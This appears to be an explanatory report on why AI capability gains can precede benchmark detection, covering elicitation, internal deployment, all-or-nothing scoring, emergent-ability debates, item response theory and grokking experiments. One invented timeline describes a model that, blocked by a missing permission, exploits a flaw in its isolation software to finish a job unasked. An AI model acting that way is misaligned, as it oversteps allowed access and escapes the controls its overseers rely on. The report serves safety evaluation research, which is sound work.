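# Why AI capability gains can arrive before benchmarks register them, and why failures are then found only after deployment

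## What a benchmark measures, and where an ability can go unseen

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. People who build or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) use benchmarks to compare models and to judge what each one can do. However, a model may gain an ability during training while its scores stay flat. The registration lag is the time between the gain and the first test in use that shows it. If people use the model during this lag, they may encounter the ability, or a failure that results from it, before any tester does.

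This problem is much smaller in ordinary software, because programmers write each function. AI developers design only the training process, and the network learns the abilities (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*), so nobody has a list of what a new model can do. Developers find out when they test it, and "sometimes not even then" (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *Declare and Justify*).

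### Training and checkpoints

Most current models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a strength, or weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. For a language model, an error means giving too little probability to the word that came next. Pre-training takes weeks or months and produces a base model, which can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. In post-training, developers make the base model usable by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). They usually alternate this work with tests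 until they are satisfied with the results.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. With a series of checkpoints, a researcher can find when the model changed. For example, *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) counts 154 checkpoints for each model in Pythia, a family of open language models. The checkpoints are closely spaced early in training and then 1,000 steps apart, where a step is one update of the weights. A researcher can therefore date a change late in Pythia's training only to within 1,000 steps.

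However, a checkpoint's low score halfway through training may partly reflect the fact that the run is unfinished. *EvoLM* (2025) found that a checkpoint from the middle of a long run scored below a model whose whole training used the same amount of data. The probable reason is that a finished run shrinks its updates towards the end, which lets the weights settle.

### From answers to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. A program sends each problem to the model, extracts the final answer from the reply, compares it with the stored answer and records a 1 or a 0. The benchmark score is the average of these results.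 A reply with sound reasoning and a slip in the last line gets a 0, the same as gibberish. A right answer also gets a 0 if the program cannot find it because the model laid it out in an unexpected way.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact match for at least part of the scoring. They also point out that the items in any benchmark are a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Only 16% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers often cannot tell a small real gain from noise.

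A benchmark score may therefore not match a model's ability. Yet according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same thing as capabilities. Here, a capability is what a model can do when used in some realistic way, whether or not a given test shows it.

### Elicitation

A model that fails when simply asked a question may succeed with a better prompt, or with a command line and twenty attempts. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget or fine-tuning that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, also lists scaffolds, which are programs that lead a model through a job step by step, and set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise one another. It cites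 research that found the gains from such techniques comparable to those from a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

A score therefore describes a model tested in a particular way. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes that a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is really a claim about a test configuration. *No Second Run* (2026) suggests running the same benchmark under several protocols and keeping the best result. Trying another protocol can raise the best score but never lower it, so, lucky guesses and memorised answers aside, that score is a lower bound on the model's capability. A low score under three protocols does not rule out a higher one under a fourth. Bengio and colleagues note that this makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a model cannot do some dangerous task.

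A little fine-tuning can reveal an ability a model already has, but enough of it will teach the model a new one, and nobody has drawn a sharp line between the two. A base model often fails a test only because it does not follow the instructions, and a short round of fine-tuning fixes that. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes briefly fine-tuning each checkpoint on the same curated examples before testing it, to expose ability that direct testing misses. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning works mainly by strengthening mechanisms already in the network, which supports treating a quick improvement as ability the model already had. Still, the date at which a model "gained" an ability can depend on how much fine-tuning the tester allows.

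### Use inside the company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use exclusively within the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects to "exclusively", because a company's staff may use a model to run experiments or produce training data while the public also has access to it, and the risks of that internal work remain after release. The objection seems right, so internal deployment here means use of a model inside the company that built it, often but not always before public release.

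Developers can use a model internally for weeks or months before they announce or release it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April.

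This report counts a model as in use from the day staff start working with it. Late detection, which means finding a dangerous ability or a failure only after that point, can therefore happen before the public has seen the model. Internal use may also give a model more freedom to act. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems with fewer safeguards and with permission to write experimental code or launch training runs. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, warns that companies might deploy such systems internally before fully assessing them, so that staff discover abilities during everyday work.

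### One timeline and four causes of delay

Suppose a company trains a model that turns out to be good at finding flaws in software. All dates in this invented example count from the start of training.

1. In week 10 the network's internals change.
2. In week 14 the ability can be drawn out by some method.
3. In week 30 a standard test shows it.
4. In week 32 people act on the result, by restricting access and warning the maintainers of vulnerable programs.

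The company's staff start using the model in week 18, and the public gets it in week 28. By the definition of capability above, the model has the ability from week 14, so the registration lag is 16 weeks, and the model is in use for the last 12 of them.

Between weeks 10 and 14, the network's weights already hold a rough mechanism for comparing the length of incoming data with the space reserved for it, which is how one spots a common kind of flaw. But a cruder tendency to flag any line that resembles a famous bug still overrides this mechanism, and no prompt or tool gets a useful answer. These four weeks come before the registration lag, because the model cannot yet do the job. Someone who examined the network's internal signals might still get early warning of the ability if they knew what to look for.

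From week 14 to week 20, the obstacle is elicitation. A tester who gave the model a command line and several attempts would see it find real flaws, but the company's testers paste in a program and ask once. The model also often refuses, because post-training has taught it to decline anything that looks like hacking. Such masking can be shallow. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which simple changes to a model restored abilities that fine-tuning had hidden. Outsiders sometimes find these abilities before the developer does. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes numerous cases in which people elicited latent abilities from models, sometimes long after release.

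In week 20 the testers switch to tools and repeated attempts, but the score stays at zero because the benchmark is too hard to detect the ability. Every task requires a complete break-in to a well-defended system, and the model finds the flaw but cannot finish the attack. A benchmark that is too easy would also hide the gain, since a model that already solves nearly every task has little room to score higher (saturation). Or the benchmark might not test the skill at all, for example if all its programs are websites and the new skill concerns operating systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists other things that benchmarks may leave out, including the tools, users and permissions that affect what a model does outside the test.

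By week 26 the testers have built a better benchmark, with tasks that range from easy to hard. Running it would reveal the ability the same day, but the next round of testing isn't until week 30. Developers plan to watch future models for early signs of a dangerous ability and stop in time. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this assumes developers will test often enough to catch the signs before the danger arrives. Nobody has a method for predicting how much time will pass between the first signs and the danger.

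Real cases will be less orderly. The causes can overlap, and fixing one may expose the next, as happened in week 20. The testers had improved their prompting, but anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that prompting had never been the problem. A better benchmark also wouldn't shorten the two weeks between the test result and the response, because people have to check a surprising number, argue about it and decide what to do.

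### Late-noticed abilities and late-noticed failures

People notice an ability late when they learn, after the model is already in use, that it can do something they thought it could not. A late discovery can be harmless. For example, an engineer might discover in week 24 that the model can find software flaws, and spend a month using it to repair the company's software.

A late-noticed failure is one in which a model in use does something that its developers or users did not want and that testing had not revealed. It need not involve an unknown ability. For example, everyone may know that a model can delete files, but testers may have missed that it deletes the wrong ones when a job runs long. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* relies on a related distinction between ability and propensity. A test may show that a model can do something without showing whether it would try to in ordinary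 use, how often it would succeed, or whether the setting would allow harm to follow.

Companies choose safeguards partly based on what they believe a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart write that if evaluators cannot get a model to perform well on the test tasks, developers assume that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy. In the invented company, managers see the string of zeros and decide to run the model in a lightly isolated part of the network, with nobody watching for intrusions. In week 24 someone gives it a long job. When a missing permission blocks it, the model finds and exploits a flaw in the isolation software to complete the job, though nobody asked it to attack anything.

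The failure in week 24 required four things: the ability, the missing safeguard, an occasion to use the ability, and a tendency to push past obstacles. Without any one of them, it would not have happened. After the public release in week 28, a user with bad intentions could supply the last two. An unnoticed ability therefore makes a late failure more likely but not certain. Incident reports will also undercount abilities that were noticed late, because many never have an occasion to cause a failure.

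### Scores that run ahead of ability

Scores can also rise before any useful ability does. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the poor match between test results and performance in the world, and much of their evidence concerns scores that overstate a model's ability. One cause is data contamination, in which the training data include the benchmark's questions and the model can recite the answers. Another is that test tasks are tidier than real ones. In one study they mention, an AI agent wrote working code that still needed considerable human effort before a real project could use it.

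Benchmarks could easily both overstate and understate the flaw-finding model's ability. In week 8, before it has learned to find any flaws, it might score 90% on a benchmark of famous bugs whose fixes are published online. In week 20, after it has learned to find flaws, it scores zero on the break-in benchmark. Adjusting both scores in the same direction would not correct them.

Several kinds of work provide evidence on how long the lag lasts. Measurement theory and training experiments can show how a gain stays hidden and roughly when it began, mostly in models small or open enough to inspect. Elicitation experiments and studies of benchmarks show how much a given test misses. Records of released models and incident reports show what people found late, under uncontrolled conditions. Calculations and written testing rules are relevant to how often we should expect more late discoveries.

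## How scoring rules can make a gradual gain look sudden or invisible

The break-in benchmark in the invented example gave no credit for an unfinished attack, and many real benchmarks also score answers as all or nothing. Under such a rule, a score can stay near zero through a long period of improvement and then rise sharply over a short one.

### Twenty steps, no partial credit

Suppose a task takes k steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the answer. If the mistakes are independent of one another, the model completes the task with probability p^k. For a task of 20 steps:

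| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

On a 20-step task that counts as correct only if every step is right, a model that improves from 50% to 80% accuracy per step gets six more steps right on average, but its score rises only from almost zero to 1%. Improving from 90% to 99% adds fewer than two correct steps but raises the score by 70 points. On longer tasks, the score stays low until per-step accuracy is even higher. With 100 steps, a model that is right 95% of the time at each step scores only 0.6%.

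Real mistakes are not independent, because one misunderstanding can spoil several steps at once. A model may also correct an earlier mistake. Both effects make success on the whole task more likely than p^k for the same average p, so the formula is a better guide to the shape of the curve than to any particular score.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Since 2022, AI researchers have argued about how many sudden gains come from scoring of this kind. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collected dozens of cases in which models performed at chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (roughly, the number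 of weights), and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

These comparisons are between models of different sizes, so they do not directly measure a lag in time. But developers have usually trained each new model with more computing power than the last, so they may see a jump between sizes as a jump from one model to its successor. A flat score can also mislead people about its cause. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, a much larger model of the same general design, later beat chance on the same test.

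Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule caused many of these jumps. They scored the same GPT-3 answers to multiplication and addition problems in two ways. Under exact match, the larger models seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly. The second score counted how many tokens (pieces of text, such as a digit or part of a word) one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer, much like the middle column of the table above. By that count, the models improved smoothly with size.

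Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade (1 if the model puts the most probability on the correct option, 0 otherwise). The significance of this percentage depends on how often BIG-Bench uses those two rules. In a more telling experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created a jump. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a cutoff, the networks seemed to gain the ability abruptly.

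A scoring rule alone can therefore produce a jump, but some jumps may have other causes. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly left open the possibility that language models have some truly emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they measured the loss, which falls continuously as the model gives more probability to the correct answer, and found that it improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because some of the jumps occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to reward.

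Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports a different objection from Jason Wei, that in arithmetic the right answer is all that matters. That seems correct for anyone deciding whether to rely on a model, since an invoice total with four of its five digits right is still wrong. But for a developer who wants advance warning, the number of wrong digits is more useful.

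### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Scoring rules do not explain every jump, because some remain under a continuous measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared their scores on 12 benchmarks with their pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematics problems, the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also plotted a continuous measure, the probability of the correct option, and the threshold remained.

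Du and colleagues also explained how one popular continuous measure can mislead. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives to each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives every option equal probability scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by spreading its probabilities evenly, without any knowledge of the subject. This weakens one of the 2023 results, in which LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks vanished under the Brier score. However, Du and colleagues found that performance rose gradually past the threshold, and the start of a gradual rise is as hard to predict from the earlier flat results as a sudden jump.

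In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues found a source of jumps unrelated to scoring. At each of several sizes, they trained 200 small models to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. They tested the models on longer numbers than any in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. But a researcher who trained one model per size, as is normal, could see a failure at one size and a success at a larger one, and conclude that the increase in size had produced the ability.

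The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the model's worst loss on any token of the answer. They found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion parameters after randomly resetting its upper layer 80 times and retraining it each time on a mixture that included exam questions. The weaker group scored near 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because those models had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. This split may therefore reflect how models learn a format more than how they learn a subject.

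Jumps also occur within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random seeds at each size. On a simple repetition task, the probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied with the seed, and some of the smaller models never jumped. Measuring probability can make a gain look somewhat more sudden, since a fall in loss from 5 to 1 raises the probability of the correct token from 0.7% to 37%. But the loss itself can also change abruptly. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in small models learning tasks such as binary addition, the loss stayed nearly flat while useful changes took place inside the network,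 and then dropped.

By late 2026, both original positions look too strong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. According to the review, which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's mechanisms is still an open question. The clearest evidence for real jumps comes from small models and narrow tasks, so it shows that they happen but not how common they are in the largest models.

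### Why scores remain hard to forecast

The dispute matters for the registration lag because a developer who could forecast an ability could have a suitable test ready before it arrived. Pre-training loss is fairly easy to forecast from smaller models, but benchmark scores are much harder. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces some of the difficulty to the wrong answers in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. If it divides the other 0.6 evenly among three wrong options, the correct option has the highest probability and the model scores 1. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it scores 0. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probability the model will give each wrong option as well as the correct one.

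They measured how much information scoring loses by checking how closely models' results on each question in a science benchmark tracked the computing power used to train them. When they used the log of the probability that a model gave the correct answer, out of everything it could have written, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they considered only the listed options, and fell again when they scored answers as right or wrong. The Brier score did not recover the lost information, because it also depends on the wrong options.

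Other scores change irregularly with scale, and nobody has established why. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to interpret. The pattern could also depend on the set-up. One common-sense test gave a clean trend in one research group's experiments and an erratic trend in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer options.

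*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes extrapolating benchmark performance as a challenge even with carefully constructed metrics, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that good metrics reduce the irregularity but cannot eliminate it. The second paper also points to a more hopeful finding, that pre-training loss corresponds well to capability across changes in model size and design, provided the training data stay the same. But developers often change their data from one model to the next, and the loss threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues found would not apply to a different data mixture.

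### The floor: successes too rare to see

Even with a good scoring rule, a small test will usually miss a low success rate. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it will score zero on a benchmark of 100 tasks, each tried once, about nine times out of ten. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this explained some of GPT-3's apparent inability to do arithmetic. When they generated many more test problems and kept the strict exact-match rule, even the smallest model scored above chance.

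Writing more problems is not always practical. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, instead give a model the same problem again and again. Their method, PassUntil, works as follows:

1. The model generates an answer with some randomness, so that its answers vary between attempts.
2. A program checks the answer immediately.
3. The process repeats until the model has succeeded r times, and the number of attempts so far is K.
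4. The estimated success rate is r/K.

If the second success comes on attempt 4,000, the estimate is 2/4,000, or one in two thousand. To save time, Hu and colleagues set r, the number of successes required, to only 1 or 2, and stopped at around 100,000 attempts if they had not reached it. A low r makes the estimate noisy. With r = 1 and a true rate of one in a thousand, the first success has a 10% chance of coming within 105 attempts, which would make the estimate at least nine times the true rate. Averaging over many problems removes some of the noise.

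The method revealed steady improvement where models had scored zero on ordinary tests. The smallest models had success rates on the order of one in 100,000. Hu and colleagues then used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of one with 2.4 billion. On a set of programming problems, they predicted 5.987% and the model scored 5.990%. Their other predictions were less exact. On a task of naming films from strings of emojis, which people had cited as an emergent ability, they predicted 0.31% and the model scored 0.26%.

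Some abilities were hard to predict even at this resolution. On at least five of eight tasks that required a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, success rose faster with model size than the standard formula allows. A developer who fitted an early trend to such a task would expect the ability to arrive later than it does. PassUntil also does not work for multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses far outnumber the rare real successes, and it needs a quick automatic check. Making a hundred thousand attempts is practical for a sum but not for a programming job that takes hours.

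Whether a one-in-a-thousand success rate amounts to a capability depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A patient with a medical question cannot pick the one good answer out of a thousand, but someone hunting for software flaws often can, because an input that exploits a flaw may visibly crash the program. With a thousand automatically checked attempts, that person has a 63% chance of at least one success. A benchmark that allows one attempt per task would most likely score the model as unable to do the task.

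### The ceiling: items that are too easy

A test also loses its sensitivity when a model solves nearly everything. Item response theory, which educational testers developed for human exams, describes how this happens. It places test takers and test items on a single scale and gives the probability that a test taker with ability θ solves an item as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the probability P is one half. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises as ability passes b. Strong models often fail an item with a low a and weak ones often solve it, perhaps because its wording is ambiguous.

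On an item with a = 1, a one-unit improvement on the scale raises a model's chance of answering correctly from 50% to 73%, or from 98% to 99.3%, depending on where it started. On a benchmark of 200 such items, the same gain in ability yields about 46 extra correct answers for a model that started at 50%, but only two or three for one that started at 98%. The smaller increase is easy to mistake for noise.

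Statisticians express this through the information that an item provides about ability, which for this model is

I = a²P(1 − P)

The more information the items provide in total, the more precisely a tester can estimate the model's ability, θ. An item provides 0.25a² at P = 0.5, but only 0.98 × 0.02 × a², or 0.0196a², at P = 0.98. A tester would need about 13 items that the model solves 98% of the time to learn as much as from one that it solves half the time. The formula is symmetrical, so an item that the model solves 2% of the time is equally uninformative. Doubling an item's discrimination, a, quadruples the information, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out. But according to *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), higher discrimination helps only modestly when an item's difficulty is far from the model's ability.

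A benchmark can have far fewer informative items than its size suggests. When *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applied the theory to several safety benchmarks, including one on hazardous biological knowledge, the vast majority of items carried little information about a typical model. *DualEval* (2026) found that the most informative 10% of items were enough to reproduce a benchmark's full ranking of models almost exactly, and suggests retiring the least informative ones. This makes sense for ranking existing models but could be a mistake for detecting new abilities, because the items that every current model fails are among the least informative today and may be the first to show a gain in the next model. *DualEval* does advise recalculating which items are informative as models improve.

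Item response theory also has trouble with items that no model has solved. The data show that such an item is hard but not how hard it is, so nobody can say how far the best model is from solving it. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that the usual calculations, which treat an item's difficulty as exactly known, assign almost no information to many items, especially for the weakest and strongest models. Allowing for uncertainty about the difficulty largely avoided this problem. Some items may therefore look useless for testing the best models only because nobody has measured their difficulty well.

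### What a smoother score cannot fix

A continuous score is most useful when a task has one known answer, because testers can then track the probability the model gives that answer. Many of the tasks that matter most have no single correct answer. A programmer can fix a bug in dozens of ways, and, as Hu and colleagues note, testers can't tell from the probability of one reference solution how often a model would find any working fix. Testers can instead give credit for intermediate stages, but then they have to guess which stages lead to success. A model that approaches the task in an unexpected way may earn no partial credit until it finishes.

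All of these methods also start from a list of tasks. Wei and colleagues wrote that we probably do not know all the tasks that language models can perform, and a better scoring rule does not add any to the list. In the invented company, partial credit for finding a flaw would have revealed the model's ability in week 20, ten weeks before the standard test did. If the benchmark had left out the skill, the score would have stayed at zero under any rule.

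## Experiments on small networks: internal change before the score moves

In the invented example, the network's internals changed in week 10, four weeks before anyone could get useful work out of it. Researchers have observed similar changes in networks small enough to inspect closely. Most of these networks learn a single artificial task with a known solution, so researchers can check how much of the solution the network has built while its score is still flat. They track this with a progress measure, a quantity computed from the network's internals that changes before test accuracy does.

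### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, described an extreme delay between fitting the training data and succeeding on examples held out of training. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97, where counting past 96 returns to 0. The networks had about 400,000 parameters. In one run, a network trained on half the entries in a division table and got almost all of them right within 1,000 steps. It had very little success on the other half until 100,000 steps, and needed close to a million to catch up. Power and colleagues called this late jump grokking.

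They had chosen the settings of that run to show how late the jump can come, and the delay depends heavily on such choices. For a table of permutations, when training data were already scarce, removing one more percentage point of the table from the training data lengthened the median wait by 40 to 50%. With plenty of data, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose more or less together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) were able to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to make it disappear on arithmetic. The lag measured in one of these experiments therefore depends on the training set-up as much as on the skill.

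### How the network adds

To find out what happens during the wait, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. It fitted those pairs early, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs.

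Nanda and colleagues then took the finished network apart and found that it adds by rotating around a circle:

1. It converts each input number, a and b, into a position on a circle, given by sin(wa), cos(wa), sin(wb) and cos(wb). The frequency w = 2πk/113 sets how far each step of one moves around the circle. With k = 14, adding 1 means moving 14/113 of a full turn.
2. It combines the two positions with a school trigonometry identity, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching one for the sine. The result is the position of the sum. Full turns cancel automatically, which takes care of counting past 112.
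3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 for the right answer and less for any other.
4. It does this at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the results and gives the highest score to the answer with the highest total.

A single frequency would leave some wrong answers nearly tied with the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to 112/113 of a turn. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If the network weighted all five frequencies equally, that answer would total about 1.4, against 5 for the right one.

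Several checks support this account. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in the network's output, its loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making its performance slightly worse. When they instead removed the directions inside the network that carry the five frequencies, the network did worse than it would have by giving every answer equal probability.

### Two losses and three phases

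Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could go back through training and measure how much of it the network had learned at each point. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the output. This loss falls as the rotation method becomes able to produce correct answers by itself. For the excluded loss, they removed only those five frequencies and tested the network on its training pairs. This loss stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as it comes to depend on rotation.

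| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network developed the rotation method over about 8,000 epochs while its training and test losses stayed flat. This was probably driven by weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. Rotation needs smaller weights than a memorised table, so weight decay favours it. Once rotation works well, weight decay also removes the memorised answers, and the test loss falls sharply.

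The test loss, a continuous measure, also stayed flat, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain this plateau. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this experiment, noise from the memorised solution badly hampers the general one until cleanup.

During circuit formation, the network could not yet add usefully. Someone who knew which five frequencies to keep could have got better answers by deleting everything else, but Nanda and colleagues identified those frequencies from the finished network. They also acknowledge that their measures apply to small networks on one task, and that they cannot use them to predict when the jump will come.

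### Parity: steady growth at chance accuracy

Nanda and colleagues took the idea of a progress measure from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studies a task on which partial knowledge does not improve accuracy. The network receives a string of random bits, say 50, and must determine whether an odd number of the bits at three secret positions are 1. It has to learn the positions from examples, and there are 19,600 possible sets of three. A network that has learned two of the positions is still right only half the time, because the third bit flips the answer in half of all cases.

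Barak and colleagues trained many designs on this task, from single artificial neurons to small transformers. In almost all of them, accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then rose sharply. The networks saw fresh examples at every step, so there was no fixed training set to memorise, unlike in grokking.

None of a million runs succeeded almost immediately, as some should have if the network produced such a curve by searching blindly until it got lucky. A blind search is as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one. Runs that started from the same weights also finished at similar times, even when they trained on different examples.

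Barak and colleagues showed mathematically that, from the start, training changes the weights attached to the secret positions slightly differently from the others. The difference is too small to affect the answers at first, but it accumulates. To track it, they recorded the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. This quantity grew steadily during the plateau and behaved differently when they trained a network on pure noise.

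They also proved how long the plateau can be for a simplified network. Let T(e) be the time at which the error rate first falls to e, n the length of the string and k the number of secret positions, with k at least 3. Then

T(0.49) / T(0) ≥ 1 − O((n/k)^(1 − k/2))

The last term shrinks as the string gets longer, so on long strings training is nearly over before the network does one percentage point better than a coin toss. With k = 4, doubling the string's length halves the bound on the share of training that remains after that point.

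However, the task does not always produce a plateau. In two of the designs, both wide networks with an unusual type of neuron, the error fell steadily from the beginning. The weight measure is also limited as a warning. It shows that something is accumulating, but a person who did not already know the task could not tell from it what the network would soon be able to do.

### When the same measures give almost no notice

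Progress measures can fail on a closely related task. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to tell whether two numbers are both odd, both even, or one of each. They adapted the restricted loss and the weight measure to this task and tried them on four runs with plateaus of at least 5,000 epochs. The restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. The weight measure levelled off early in training and then hardly changed. *ILDR* (2026) reports that another popular indicator, the overall size of the weights, usually shifts at the moment of the jump or afterwards.

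Lin and Wang found an earlier change by disturbing the network instead of just observing it. They raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, returned it to normal and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised, meaning that it succeeded on unseen examples. Early in the plateau, the size of the disturbance had no consistent relation to the effect. In one run, this changed at around epoch 5,000, roughly 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90% accuracy. From then on, larger increases reliably brought generalisation forward and larger decreases delayed it.

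A developer could not use this method as an early warning, because it can date an internal change only once the outcome is known. To measure the effect of each disturbance, Lin and Wang had to keep training the disturbed network until it generalised, and they trained 3,310 disturbed copies for this one run.

Of 1,000 networks trained on the task, only 177 ended with at least 95% accuracy on unseen examples, and Lin and Wang studied 30 that had a long plateau followed by a sharp rise. Because of this selection, their results describe what happens inside a plateau but are little help in estimating how common plateaus are.

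### Quiet features

The measures so far track an algorithm as a whole, whereas Naidu and colleagues looked for separate pieces of it. Their small models also had a long flat stretch before the loss fell. The team used ten textbook problems, including binary addition and multiplication, searching through a network of points, and finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. Each model saw every training example at most once, so it could not memorise the answers first and generalise later. This is somewhat closer to how developers train large language models than the grokking experiments are.

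For each problem, Naidu and colleagues listed the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would produce. In binary addition, one of these is the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when both digits are 1. They then trained linear probes to find these results inside the network. A linear probe is a simple formula used to predict a quantity from the network's internal signals. If it predicts the carry well on new examples, the signals contain information about the carry. As a baseline, they ran the same probes on networks with random weights.

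Some intermediate results, called quiet features, became readable while the loss was still flat. They included the carry in addition and multiplication, the queue of points still to visit in a search, and whether the previous number in a list was negative. Other results became readable only as the loss fell, such as the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers ending at the current one.

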